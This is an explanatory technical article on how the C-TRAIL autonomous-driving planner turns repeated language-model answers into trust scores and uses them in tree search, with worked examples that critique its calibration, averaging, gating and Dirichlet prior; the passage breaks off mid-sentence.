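# How driving systems score the reliability of language-model judgements before planning with them

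## What does a language model tell a driving planner, and what would it mean to trust it?

An automated driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Since 2023, researchers have been adding large language models to these systems. A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. Many recent ones also accept images and are called vision-language or multimodal models. The driving system sends the model a description of the traffic, and the model returns an answer, such as that a certain car is ahead and to the right, or that the vehicle should slow down. Because the answer may be wrong, some systems attach a trust score to it, which is any number that sets how far the rest of the software relies on the answer. *C-TRAIL* (Cui, Tang and colleagues,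 2026) computes this score largely by sending the same prompt several times and measuring how well the answers agree.

### From sensors to steering

Driving software usually works in three stages. Perception software turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A planner uses that list to decide what the vehicle should do. A controller converts the decision into throttle, brake and steering commands and corrects the errors that build up as the vehicle moves. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) divides planning into route planning (which roads to take to the destination), behaviour planning (lane changes, overtaking, merging) and motion planning in a narrow sense (the exact path, in real time). Papers on language models often combine behaviour and motion planning, so their motion planner chooses both the manoeuvre and the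 path over the next few seconds.

C-TRAIL's planner produces a new plan every five to ten seconds and hands it to a controller that updates every 100 milliseconds. A language model is fast enough only for the planner. In *LanguageMPC*, Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023) measured an average delay of about 2.5 seconds per decision with GPT-3.5, during which a car at motorway speed (24 metres per second) travels 60 metres. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this division of work a dual system, in which a slow vision-language model does the reasoning while a fast driving module generates the path and controls the car.

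*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a sensor encoder for rapid reactions alongside a vision-language model for complex reasoning. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says Waymo uses this technology in its commercial fleet, and gives a police officer directing traffic around a crashed vehicle as an example of a scene that needs such reasoning. However, the labels in a diagram from Waymo's 2026 conference slides include embeddings (internal numerical representations) as well as text, and the diagram shows a decoder producing the driving actions. Counting how often repeated answers agree requires output in discrete words, which the research systems that use this method have. It isn't obvious how to apply the method to embeddings.

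### Two kinds of judgement

The language model gives the planner two kinds of commonsense judgement. One is a description of the scene, typically a relation between two vehicles. The other is a recommended meta-action, a coarse driving decision such as faster, slower, keep lane or change lane. In some systems the meta-action largely determines the path. The model in *DriveMA* (2026) first predicts a meta-action and then generates the path conditioned on it, so a bad meta-action can lead to a bad path.

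Cui and colleagues print a sample prompt that shows both kinds. The ego vehicle, which the software drives, is in lane 1 of a four-lane highway at 24.03 metres per second. Vehicle 992 is 14.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right, travelling at 17.25 metres per second. Vehicle 712 is in the ego vehicle's lane, 34.1 metres ahead, travelling at 22.84 metres per second and braking. The language model must choose one relation for each neighbouring vehicle from a list of eight (ahead, right-ahead, left-back and so on) and exactly one of five actions: idle, faster, slower, turn left or turn right, where "turn" means a lane change.

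Anyone can check the relations against the coordinates, which place vehicle 992 right-ahead and vehicle 712 ahead. The action is harder to check. Slowing down looks sensible, because the gap to vehicle 712 would close in about six seconds if both cars in lane 1 held their present acceleration. Yet the output that Cui and colleagues label as correct recommends turning left, even though the coordinates suggest that lane 1 is the leftmost lane. Their examples of incorrect output are all errors of form (a missing field, an action that is not on the list, two actions at once), so "correct" in that figure may mean little more than well formed. Recommended actions, unlike relations, often have no ground truth against which to test a trust score.

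Language models make enough planning errors to justify scoring their reliability. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) reports 80.14% planning accuracy for a recent meta-action planner on 574 manually verified test samples, which leaves about 114 wrong. Older general-purpose models did worse on tasks that involved timing. In *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, Pei, Wu and colleagues gave several of them the British theory test for learner drivers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed the multiple-choice part with 88.21% against a pass mark of 86%, but it failed the part that requires spotting a developing hazard on video. Fewer than one in five of its hazard alarms were correct.

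### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a numerical score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at $T=1$, the same scores give 69, 26 and 5 per cent at $T=0.7$, the setting in C-TRAIL. As $T$ approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. Raising $T$ above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable.

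A single unlikely draw can matter more than those percentages suggest, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. *CALMM-Drive* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this for models that write out their reasoning before they decide. A small variation in an intermediate step changes the rest of the text and can lead to a different driving decision. This motivates repeated querying, which means sending the same prompt several times with random sampling and generating each answer independently. The model and the prompt stay the same, however, so any flaw in either affects every draw.

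The first planners of this kind used the model's answers without checking them first. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) decoded one answer per second into one of five meta-actions, and a second model looked for mistakes only after the drive had ended. *GPT-Driver* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write out a meta-action and a three-second path of six points. Sha and colleagues let the model choose how heavily the controller should weigh the model's own advice, which one of their diagrams labels "confidence adjustment", but they describe no independent check on that choice. *Hybrid-Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used hand-written rules to remove unreasonable actions before the model chose. Those rules limit the damage a bad answer can do, but they do not measure how reliable the chosen answer is.

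### A planner that searches

A planner can try actions out in simulation and treat the model's answer as a hint instead of obeying it. C-TRAIL does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The search starts from the present traffic scene and runs many short trials. Each trial follows a tree of action sequences already examined, and at every branch it prefers actions that have done well so far or have rarely been tried. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds that situation, continues with random actions up to a cut-off, and totals the rewards and penalties along the way. It then uses that total to update the average result of every action on the path, which helps guide the next trial. When the trials are over, the planner takes whichever first action the search tried most often. Five actions over ten steps make nearly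 ten million sequences, and C-TRAIL runs only fifty trials per decision, so a hint about where to look first matters a lot, and the trust score sets how strongly that hint influences the search.

### Agreement and entropy

The simplest basis for such a score is agreement, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. If five queries about vehicle 992 return "right-ahead" three times and "ahead" twice, agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Agreement is also 0.6 if they return "right-ahead" three times, "ahead" once and "right" once, although these answers are more scattered.

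Shannon entropy picks up the difference. If $p_k$ is the share of answers that give option $k$, then

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the three-two split has an entropy of $-(0.6\log 0.6+0.4\log 0.4)\approx 0.67$, and the three-one-one split has an entropy of about 0.95. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0, and five different ones have an entropy of $\log 5\approx 1.61$, the maximum for five answers. C-TRAIL subtracts an entropy penalty, which is a multiple of the entropy, from the agreement.

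Agreement and entropy measure only how much the sampled answers vary, so five identical wrong answers get the same scores as five identical right ones. Both also depend on the sampling temperature. Lowering it makes the answers agree more without making the model more accurate about the traffic. A score of 0.8 at one temperature is therefore not the same evidence as 0.8 at another, and comparisons between systems that sample differently need some care.

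### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

"Can the planner trust this score?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

Calibration is the match between the score, read as a probability, and how often answers at that score are right. Among answers with a score near 0.8, about 80 per cent should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error. Sort the answers into groups of similar score, take the gap in each group between the average score and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

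$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in group $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of those answers that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average score. The best possible value is zero, which means that $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are equal in every group.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of correct answers that a filter keeps against the share of wrong answers that it lets through, as its threshold loosens. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5,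 and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

Under selective use, the planner discards every judgement whose reliability score falls below a threshold. The filter's value depends on both the accuracy of the remaining judgements and its coverage, the share of judgements it keeps. High accuracy at 10 per cent coverage may be of little use, since the planner then drives without the model nine times out of ten.

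The ten invented answers below, sorted by score, show how far these can come apart.

| Answer | Trust score | Correct? | Coverage if the filter stops here | Accuracy of the kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.97 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.96 | yes | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.95 | yes | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.94 | no | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.93 | yes | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.92 | no | 70% | 71% |
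| 8 | 0.91 | no | 80% | 63% |
| 9 | 0.90 | no | 90% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.89 | no | 100% | 50% |

Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs, and the score ranks the correct answer higher in 24 of them (the exception is answers 5 and 6). The AUROC is therefore 0.96, which is excellent, but the calibration is very poor. The five highest-scoring answers have an average score of 0.96 and four are right, a gap of 0.16. The other five have an average score of 0.91 and only one is right, a gap of 0.71. With these two groups, the expected calibration error is 0.435. An engineer who reads the score as a probability and keeps every answer at 0.90 or above keeps nine answers, four of them wrong. A threshold of 0.95 keeps four answers, all of them right, but finding that threshold requires a set of answers whose correctness is already known.

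A score can also be well calibrated but unable to separate right answers from wrong ones. If all ten answers get a score of 0.5, the expected calibration error is zero because half of them are right, but the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Which property of the score matters depends on how the planner uses it. A filter needs only a good ranking and a well-placed threshold. C-TRAIL multiplies the language model's influence on the search by the score, so the score's size matters as well as the ranking. With the scores in the table, the worst answer would get about nine-tenths as much influence as the best.

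### Ignorance, or more than one good answer

All of this assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, which is often false for driving decisions. Yao and colleagues give two reasons why a model's answers vary. The model may lack the knowledge to answer, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. Or the task may have more than one acceptable solution, which Yao and colleagues class as aleatoric uncertainty. In their example, a car behind a slower one can reasonably either accelerate to overtake or cruise behind it.

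Counts of repeated answers do not distinguish a mistake about the scene from a choice between two safe actions. In the highway scene, five answers might again split three to two. If they split between right-ahead and ahead for vehicle 992, two answers contradict the coordinates, and the planner has good reason to discount the judgement. If they split between slower and idle, there may be nothing wrong, because the gap to vehicle 712 is 34 metres and for now closes at only 1.2 metres per second, so braking a second later would also be acceptable. Agreement is 0.6 and entropy 0.67 in both cases, so a score that penalises the spread would treat a choice between two safe actions as confusion.

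The same ambiguity appears in the prompts. Wen and colleagues note that the examples in a DiLu prompt need not be consistent. They show a prompt with three remembered scenes, chosen for their similarity to the present one, where the decision was to keep speed in two and to decelerate in the third. If a model given these examples varies between the same two actions from one query to the next, it is arguably following its prompt faithfully.

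Several driving actions may be acceptable in the same scene, but at most one or two of the eight relation labels can fit a given pair of vehicle positions. C-TRAIL measures agreement on the relations rather than the actions, so acceptable variety in the driving decision doesn't lower the score. However, this means the agreement part of the score measures the reliability of the model's scene description, even though it is used to strengthen or weaken the recommended action as a hint to the planner.

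## How is a trust score computed from repeated answers?

C-TRAIL gives each vehicle near the ego vehicle two scores. Commonsense trust measures how well repeated answers agree on where that vehicle is. Kinematic trust measures whether the motion involved is physically plausible. C-TRAIL combines the two scores into the single trust value that the search uses.

### Five answers to one prompt

The software builds each prompt from a template, and it can count matching answers because the model must choose from fixed lists of eight relations and five actions. If the model could describe a car's position in its own words, the software would first have to determine whether "just ahead on the right" and "front-right" were the same answer.

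Cui and colleagues send the prompt five times, at a temperature of 0.7, to either GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o. Each answer covers every neighbouring vehicle, so each vehicle receives five votes. But votes on different vehicles aren't independent. An answer that confuses left and right will probably do so for every vehicle, so if ten vehicles each have one dissenting vote, all ten votes may come from a single bad answer.

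The boundary between two neighbouring relations is partly conventional. Vehicle 992 in the sample prompt is 14.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right, one lane over. It is "right-ahead" if the labels follow the lanes, but "ahead" if they divide the circle around the car into eight equal sectors, because "ahead" then extends 22.5 degrees to either side and the vehicle's bearing is about 15 degrees. A split between these two labels may therefore reflect their ambiguity rather than confusion about the vehicle's position.

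The five actions match those of Highway-env, the open-source simulator that Cui and colleagues use for their simulated tests. According to *Actions*, a page of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the simulator, a lane change shifts the target lane, "faster" and "slower" shift the target speed, and low-level controllers then steer and accelerate towards the new target. If an action is unavailable, such as moving further out from the outermost lane, the simulator treats it as idle.

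This edge-of-road rule matters for the sample prompt. Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.road* places the first lane of a standard straight road at lateral position zero and each further lane one lane width beyond it. Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.lane* sets the default width to 4 metres. In the prompt, the ego vehicle is at lateral position zero and vehicle 992, on its right, is at 4. On the default layout, the ego vehicle therefore has no lane to its left, and the left turn that Cui and colleagues label as correct would have the same effect as idle. They report failures in which the model recommended a left turn and the simulator carried out idle. They class these as mapping errors, and the edge-of-road rule could explain some of them.

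### From votes to commonsense trust

For vehicle $i$, let $p_{i,k}$ be the share of the answers that give relation $k$. Commonsense trust is

$$c^{\mathrm{llm}}_i=\max_k p_{i,k}-\alpha H_i,\qquad \alpha=0.3$$

The first term is agreement. With five votes, it ranges from 0.2, when every answer differs, to 1. The second term is the entropy penalty, where $H_i$ is the Shannon entropy of the vote shares. With five votes and natural logarithms, the penalty is at most 0.48.

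Five votes can split in only seven ways. The scores below come from applying the formula with natural logarithms. Cui and colleagues do not report them.

| How the five votes split | Agreement | Entropy | Penalty | Commonsense trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
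| 2–1–1–1 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.48 | −0.28 |

The score isn't a probability. It can be negative, and a score of 0.65 doesn't mean that the label has a 65 per cent chance of being right. A 2–1–1–1 split scores very close to zero, but its most common label may still be right. Finding out how often a 4–1 majority is right requires checking many 4–1 splits against the real positions.

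A single vehicle's score is also very coarse. Filters with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95 give the same result because both keep only unanimous votes. The first dissenting vote causes the largest drop in the table, from 1.00 to 0.65. A second vote for the same rival answer lowers the score by only another 0.25.

Two implementation details can change these scores considerably. One is the base of the logarithm. In base 2, the 4–1 split would score 0.58 instead of 0.65, the 3–2 split would score 0.31 instead of 0.40, and the 2–2–1 split would be slightly negative. The other is how the software handles a malformed answer, such as one that omits a vehicle. Suppose four answers agree and the fifth is unusable. The vehicle scores 1.00 if the software discards the fifth answer and divides by four, but 0.65 if it counts that answer as a vote for something else.

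### What the entropy penalty adds

For five votes, the penalty affects the ranking only by separating splits with the same agreement, 3–2 from 3–1–1 and 2–2–1 from 2–1–1–1. Everywhere else in the table, entropy rises as agreement falls, so no positive value of $\alpha$ can reverse the order of two splits. With more votes, the penalty can reverse the order. Out of ten votes, a 5–5 split scores 0.29 and a 6–1–1–1–1 split scores 0.23, although the second has higher agreement. If the planner used the score only to filter single vehicles, removing the penalty would make little difference, provided that the threshold was also adjusted.

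However, C-TRAIL also uses the size of the score, and the penalty widens its range from 0.2–1.0 to −0.28–1.0, so disagreement lowers the score more. A 3–2 split scores 0.40, whereas agreement alone would give it 0.60.

The penalty may break the tie between 3–2 and 3–1–1 the wrong way. It favours 3–2 on the grounds that fewer different answers mean less confusion. But the leading label is one vote ahead in a 3–2 split and two votes ahead in a 3–1–1 split, so a score based on the winner's margin would rank them the other way round. If the model's true probabilities equalled the vote shares, the runner-up in the 3–2 case would beat the leader in 32 per cent of fresh sets of five answers. In the 3–1–1 case, one of the two rivals would beat the leader outright about 14 per cent of the time, with a tie for first place in another 17 per cent. The 3–1–1 winner would therefore be less likely to lose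 outright on a repeat, yet it gets the lower score. Testing is needed to show which winner is more often correct, and the answer could differ between models.

The formula also treats all labels as equally different. Three votes for "ahead" and two for "right-ahead" score 0.40, and so do three votes for "ahead" and two for "left-back". The first split is between neighbouring directions and may only reflect the boundary problem described above. In the second, two answers put the car on the opposite side of the ego vehicle. This difference matters for planning, and a score that accounted for the angle between labels could capture it.

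### One number for many vehicles

The planner needs one trust value per scene, so C-TRAIL averages over the vehicles. Suppose the ego vehicle has five neighbours. The answers are unanimous on four of them and split 3–2 on the fifth. The average commonsense trust is

$$\frac{1+1+1+1+0.40}{5}=0.88$$

which looks reassuring. If the fifth vehicle is the one directly in front, it may be the only one that matters for the next few seconds, and the model is unsure where it is.

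The more vehicles a scene contains, the more its average score can hide disagreement about one of them. A contested vehicle that scores 0.40 alone gives an average of 0.70 with one neighbour on which the answers all agree, 0.88 with four and 0.94 with nine. The added cars don't make the contested one any clearer. They may be easy to place only because they are far behind in the same lane, but each counts as much as the car in front.

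The average can also rank two scenes in the wrong order. If four vehicles in a scene have unanimous votes and the fifth gets five different answers, the average is 0.74, even though the model is plainly guessing about the fifth. If every vehicle in another scene has a 4–1 split, perhaps because only one of the five answers was bad throughout, the average is 0.65. The planner would rely more on the model in the first scene, which seems backwards.

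Taking the lowest score instead of the average would expose the weak relation, but it would make the trust score too low too often in heavy traffic. If each of ten vehicles has a 90 per cent chance of a unanimous vote, independently of the others, all ten are unanimous only 35 per cent of the time. The planner would then discount the model in most such scenes, often because of cars that don't affect the decision. An average that gave more weight to vehicles the ego vehicle could soon hit would probably be a better compromise.

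C-TRAIL also applies trust to individual vehicles, which avoids the averaging problem but can discard a real vehicle. In one failure that Cui and colleagues describe, the system filtered out an approaching vehicle at this stage and planned as if the lane were clear. Disagreement about a vehicle's label is no reason to doubt that the vehicle exists, since the perception software has already detected it, so the planner should keep the vehicle even when trust in its label is low.

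### Kinematic trust

The second score leaves the votes aside and looks at motion. It is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$c^{\mathrm{kin}}_i=\omega_1 s_{i,1}+\omega_2 s_{i,2}+\omega_3 s_{i,3}+\omega_4 s_{i,4},\qquad \omega_1=\dots=\omega_4=0.25$$

Each $s_{i,j}$ scores one aspect of the vehicle's motion. The settings for these scores include a maximum speed of 40 metres per second and a decay rate of 0.5 for acceleration.

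Because the four terms are weighted equally and added, high scores on three can make up for a very low score on the fourth. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a motion that fails one test completely and passes the others perfectly scores 0.75. If the acceleration term decays exponentially at the stated rate, an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared scores $e^{-2.5}\approx 0.08$ on that term, but the total is still 0.77 when the other three are perfect. Taking the lowest term or multiplying the terms would be a more natural test of feasibility, because an action that violates one physical limit is impossible however well it respects the other three.

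Such a score may also catch few bad recommendations in this simulator. The default target speeds in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* are 20, 25 and 30 metres per second, so "faster" never sets a target above 30, and a limit of 40 can't rule out any "faster" recommendation. The default actions are mostly feasible by design, because the simulator's own controllers carry them out.

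The clearest exception is a lane change where no lane exists, as in the sample prompt. To catch it, the software has to check the road layout, since speed and acceleration limits don't help. In the simulator's default intersection scenario, the agent can't change lanes at all. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, it controls only its speed there, and an automatic controller steers. Two of the five actions in the prompt would then do nothing.

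A feasible action can also be unsafe. A car travelling at 24 metres per second can easily speed up to 30, even when vehicle 712 is braking 34 metres in front of it.

The timing of the measurements also limits the score. C-TRAIL uses the trust value as an input to its search, but recomputes kinematic trust only after the search has picked an action, the simulator has carried it out, and the software has received the vehicles' new positions, speeds and headings. The value the planner uses can therefore reflect the present state, or how well earlier motion matched expectations, but not the outcome of the action it is considering. In the tests, this outcome arrives one step, or one second, later. In deployment, where plans last five to ten seconds, that is a long time to wait for a measurement that might have changed the decision.

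### The gate

C-TRAIL multiplies the two scores and applies a sigmoid gate. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A gate that acts on the product $x=c^{\mathrm{llm}}_i\,c^{\mathrm{kin}}_i$ would have the general form

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-\theta)}}$$

The gate is half open when the product equals the threshold $\theta$, and the steepness $k$ sets how abruptly it opens. Cui and colleagues present a table as a summary of all their hyperparameters (settings a designer chooses by hand), but it omits the gate's threshold, its steepness, and the level of trust below which the planner ignores the language model altogether.

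These numbers matter a lot. Take two vehicles, both with a kinematic trust of 0.9, one with a 3–2 split and one with a unanimous vote. Their products are 0.36 and 0.90. Three invented pairs of settings treat them very differently:

| Threshold $\theta$ | Steepness $k$ | Gate value for the 3–2 split | Gate value for the unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
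| 0.5 | 20 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The contested vehicle gets about 70 per cent of the unanimous vehicle's gate value with the second pair of settings, and about 6 per cent with the third. The unanimous vehicle ranks higher in all three rows, so the gate doesn't change how single vehicles are ranked. It does change the scale of the scores, and therefore their calibration and their average over the scene. Anyone who rebuilt the system from the published settings would have to guess the gate settings, and could end up with a planner that behaves quite differently from the original.

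Multiplication also ranks motions in the wrong order when commonsense trust is negative, because the more plausible motion gets the lower product. Five different answers give a commonsense trust of −0.28. Multiplying this by a kinematic trust of 0.9 gives −0.25, while multiplying it by 0.1 gives −0.03. The sigmoid would turn both products into small positive numbers but keep the wrong order. This should be rare, since it takes five different answers about one car, and setting negative scores to zero before multiplying would prevent it.

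### When all five answers are wrong

Neither score compares the relation label with the vehicle's measured position. Commonsense trust depends only on the vote shares, so it would stay the same if every "right-ahead" became "left-back". Kinematic trust uses measured motion but not the relation label, so changing the label can't change the score. The product of the two scores is therefore the same whether the label is correct or wrong, and so is the result of any gate applied to it.

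A systematic error of this kind could easily arise from the prompt. In the sample coordinates, a larger lateral position means further to the right, but many robotics systems use positive values for the left. A model that follows the robotics convention would read vehicle 992 as left-ahead, and because the mistake is not random, it can recur in all five answers. If it does, commonsense trust is 1.00, the highest possible value. If the model misreads every other car in the same way, the average is also 1.00, and the planner gives the most weight to a description with left and right reversed. Cui and colleagues check relations against measured positions when they evaluate the system, but the score formula does not, even though the prompt contains the coordinates that expose the mistake.

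A relation that is correct when the software sends the prompt can also be wrong by the time the planner uses it. Vehicle 992 is 14.6 metres ahead, and the ego vehicle is gaining on it at 6.8 metres per second. If both hold their speed, the ego vehicle draws level after 2.2 seconds, and "right-ahead" stops being true. In the highway tests, building the prompt and querying the model takes 13.4 seconds per decision on average. A simulator can pause the traffic while it waits. On a road, the five answers would still agree, but the ego vehicle would have passed the car about eleven seconds earlier. Cui and colleagues suggest stored responses or a locally run model to cut the delay, but plans cover at least five seconds, so the relation would stop being true before the plan ended even if the answer were instant.

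C-TRAIL does update its scores after each action, and Cui and colleagues write that the new vehicle positions make it possible to reassess the relations. For commonsense trust, though, the reassessment consists of applying the vote formula again, and that formula has no term for a position. The update then moves the result slightly towards a neutral value of 0.5. For a vehicle that the sensors still detect, the new score is

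$$c'_i=\gamma_t\,\tilde c_i+(1-\gamma_t)\times 0.5,\qquad \gamma_t=0.95+0.05\,\sigma(\kappa_r r_t)$$

Here $\tilde c_i$ is the freshly computed commonsense trust, $r_t$ is the reward for the last action, $\sigma$ is a sigmoid and $\kappa_r$ sets how sensitive the update is to the reward. A collision gives a low reward, which lowers $\gamma_t$ towards 0.95 but never below it. If the answers are again unanimous, $\tilde c_i$ is 1.00 and the updated score can't fall below $0.95+0.025=0.975$. The reductions don't build up, because a fresh score replaces the old one at every step while the vehicle stays in view. A car that the model misplaces in the same way every time therefore keeps at least 97.5 per cent of full commonsense trust, even if the plan ends in a crash.

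For scores below 0.5, the same formula raises the score after a bad outcome instead of lowering it. A 3–2 split scores 0.398 before rounding, and a very bad outcome raises it to about 0.403. Five of the seven possible splits score below 0.5, so for most kinds of disagreement a collision leads to slightly more trust than a success does.

Cui and colleagues also train the system to minimize a trust loss, which is the trust value $C_t$ multiplied by the squared error in the planner's forecast of future reward. They argue that a large error under high trust pushes the system to lower its trust. The derivative of this loss with respect to $C_t$ is the squared error, which is never negative, so this term can only push trust down. The strength of that push depends on how badly the planner forecast the reward, not on whether the language model placed vehicle 992 on the correct side. It is also unclear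 what training would adjust, since the vote shares come from a language model that this training leaves unchanged, and the weights in both scores are fixed by hand.

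## How does the score change the planner's choice?

C-TRAIL's tree search uses the trust score in two places. The score scales the parameters of a random distribution that turns the language model's action votes into a starting preference, and it multiplies the term in the selection rule that makes the search try actions it has tried less often. As printed, the formulas do not make low trust flatten the preference or shift the search towards exploration, although Cui and colleagues write that it does both. The calculations below apply the printed formulas with the published settings. Cui and colleagues do not report these results, and their released code may differ from the printed formulas.

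### From action votes to a prior

In tree search, a prior is a set of probabilities for how promising each action looks before any trial has run. Each of C-TRAIL's five answers recommends one action, which counts as a vote. The software calculates $f(a)$ by adding 0.1 to each action's share of the votes, so that an action with no votes keeps some chance. If all five answers for the highway scene recommend "slower" because vehicle 712 is braking ahead, $f(a)$ is 1.1 for "slower" and 0.1 for each of the other four actions.

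C-TRAIL then draws the prior at random from a Dirichlet distribution. One draw from this distribution is a complete set of probabilities, here five numbers that add up to 1. Each action has a positive parameter $\alpha(a)$. An action's average share over many draws is its own parameter divided by the total, and a larger total keeps individual draws closer to that average. C-TRAIL sets

$$\alpha(a)=f(a)\,(1+\beta C_t),\qquad \beta=1.5$$

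where $C_t$ is the trust value for the scene. Trust multiplies every parameter by the same factor, so it cancels from the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(a)]=\frac{f(a)(1+\beta C_t)}{\sum_b f(b)(1+\beta C_t)}=\frac{f(a)}{\sum_b f(b)}=\frac{1.1}{1.5}\approx 0.73$$

The average prior for "slower" is 0.73 whether trust is zero or one. Only the scatter of the draws changes.

| Trust | $\alpha$ for "slower" | $\alpha$ for each other action | Average prior for "slower" | Standard deviation | Average entropy of one draw | Chance that "slower" gets less than half |
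|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 18% |
| 1 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 15% |

The entropy column is the most direct evidence against the claim about flattening. A flatter prior has higher entropy, up to 1.61 for five equal probabilities, but the typical draw has *lower* entropy when trust is low, because a Dirichlet draw with small parameters tends to put most of the probability on one action. *OLIVAW* (2021), which describes a program that plays the board game Othello, notes the same tendency for parameters below 1 and uses it to make the search follow one move in depth. C-TRAIL's prior is therefore more erratic at low trust. It usually gives "slower" a probability even higher than 0.73, but occasionally favours an action nobody recommended.

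Disagreement about the action flattens the average prior. A 3–2 split between "slower" and "idle" gives averages of 0.47 and 0.33, and five different recommendations give 0.2 each. This flattening comes from the votes in $f(a)$ and would happen without any trust score. The individual draws are lopsided even when their average is flat. With five different recommendations, their average entropy is 0.87 at zero trust and 1.20 at full trust, so here too higher trust gives the flatter prior.

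### One draw for fifty trials

C-TRAIL's pseudocode samples the prior once per decision, before the search begins, and all fifty trials use that sample. The search can therefore start from quite different priors in two identical scenes with identical votes, and running more trials within a decision doesn't average out the difference.

Dirichlet randomness in tree search comes from AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Cui and colleagues cite as an inspiration, but AlphaZero uses it more sparingly than C-TRAIL does. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that training added Dirichlet noise to the prior only at the root of the tree (the current position), and that each search ran 800 simulations. *BRExIt* (2022), a study of agents that model their opponents, gives the mixture as one quarter noise and three quarters prior. Its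 own searches omitted the noise because they ran only 50 simulations, too few for the results to outweigh the randomness. C-TRAIL also runs 50 simulations, and its prior is entirely a random draw.

This may explain some of the failures that Cui and colleagues call policy errors, in which the prior gives similar probabilities to conflicting actions. In their example, the planner accelerates with a vehicle directly ahead. They suggest querying the language model more times and taking a majority vote. If an unlucky draw caused the failure, more queries would help little, but using the average of the distribution would remove the problem without extra queries. Trust would then have no effect on the prior, because it cancels out of the average.

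The search also uses the same draw at every level of the tree. If the model recommends "slower" because vehicle 712 is braking now, the search still favours "slower" in imagined scenes several seconds later, even when vehicle 712 is no longer in the way. AlphaZero's neural network computes a new prior for each position that the search adds. This would be too slow for C-TRAIL, because its language-model stage takes 13.4 seconds per scene on the highway, and fifty new scenes would take about eleven minutes.

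### The trust-weighted selection rule

At each branch, C-TRAIL picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+\frac{\lambda\,C_t\,\pi(a)\,\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},\qquad \lambda=1$$

$Q(a)$ is the average return (total discounted reward) from trials that took action $a$ at that branch, $N$ counts the visits to the branch, and $n(a)$ counts how often the search has taken $a$ there. The second term, the exploration bonus, grows as the search takes other actions at the branch and shrinks each time it takes $a$.

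Without $C_t$, this is the rule used in AlphaZero, usually called PUCT, as Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, set it out. Trust therefore acts as an adjustable exploration constant. When the search has already tried both of two actions, this works much as Cui and colleagues intend. Say "slower" has a prior of 0.73 and a rival has 0.07, and each has had 25 of the fifty trials. The two then score equally if the rival's average return is higher by

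$$C_t\,(0.733-0.067)\,\frac{\sqrt{50}}{26}\approx 0.18\,C_t$$

Cui and colleagues report a trust value of about 0.89 in ordinary highway driving, and 0.43 after they replaced some of the relations with wrong ones. Lower trust should make the model's recommendation easier to overrule, and here it halves the lead that a rival option needs in the simulated results, from about 0.16 to 0.08.

The trouble is that the bonus does two jobs. It pulls the search towards the recommended action, and it is also the only reason to try any action whose current average isn't the highest. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) showed that the visit counts produced by AlphaZero's rule track the solution of an optimisation problem. With C-TRAIL's trust inserted, and in the form that Frankston and Howard give, the problem is to choose the action shares $y(a)$ that maximise

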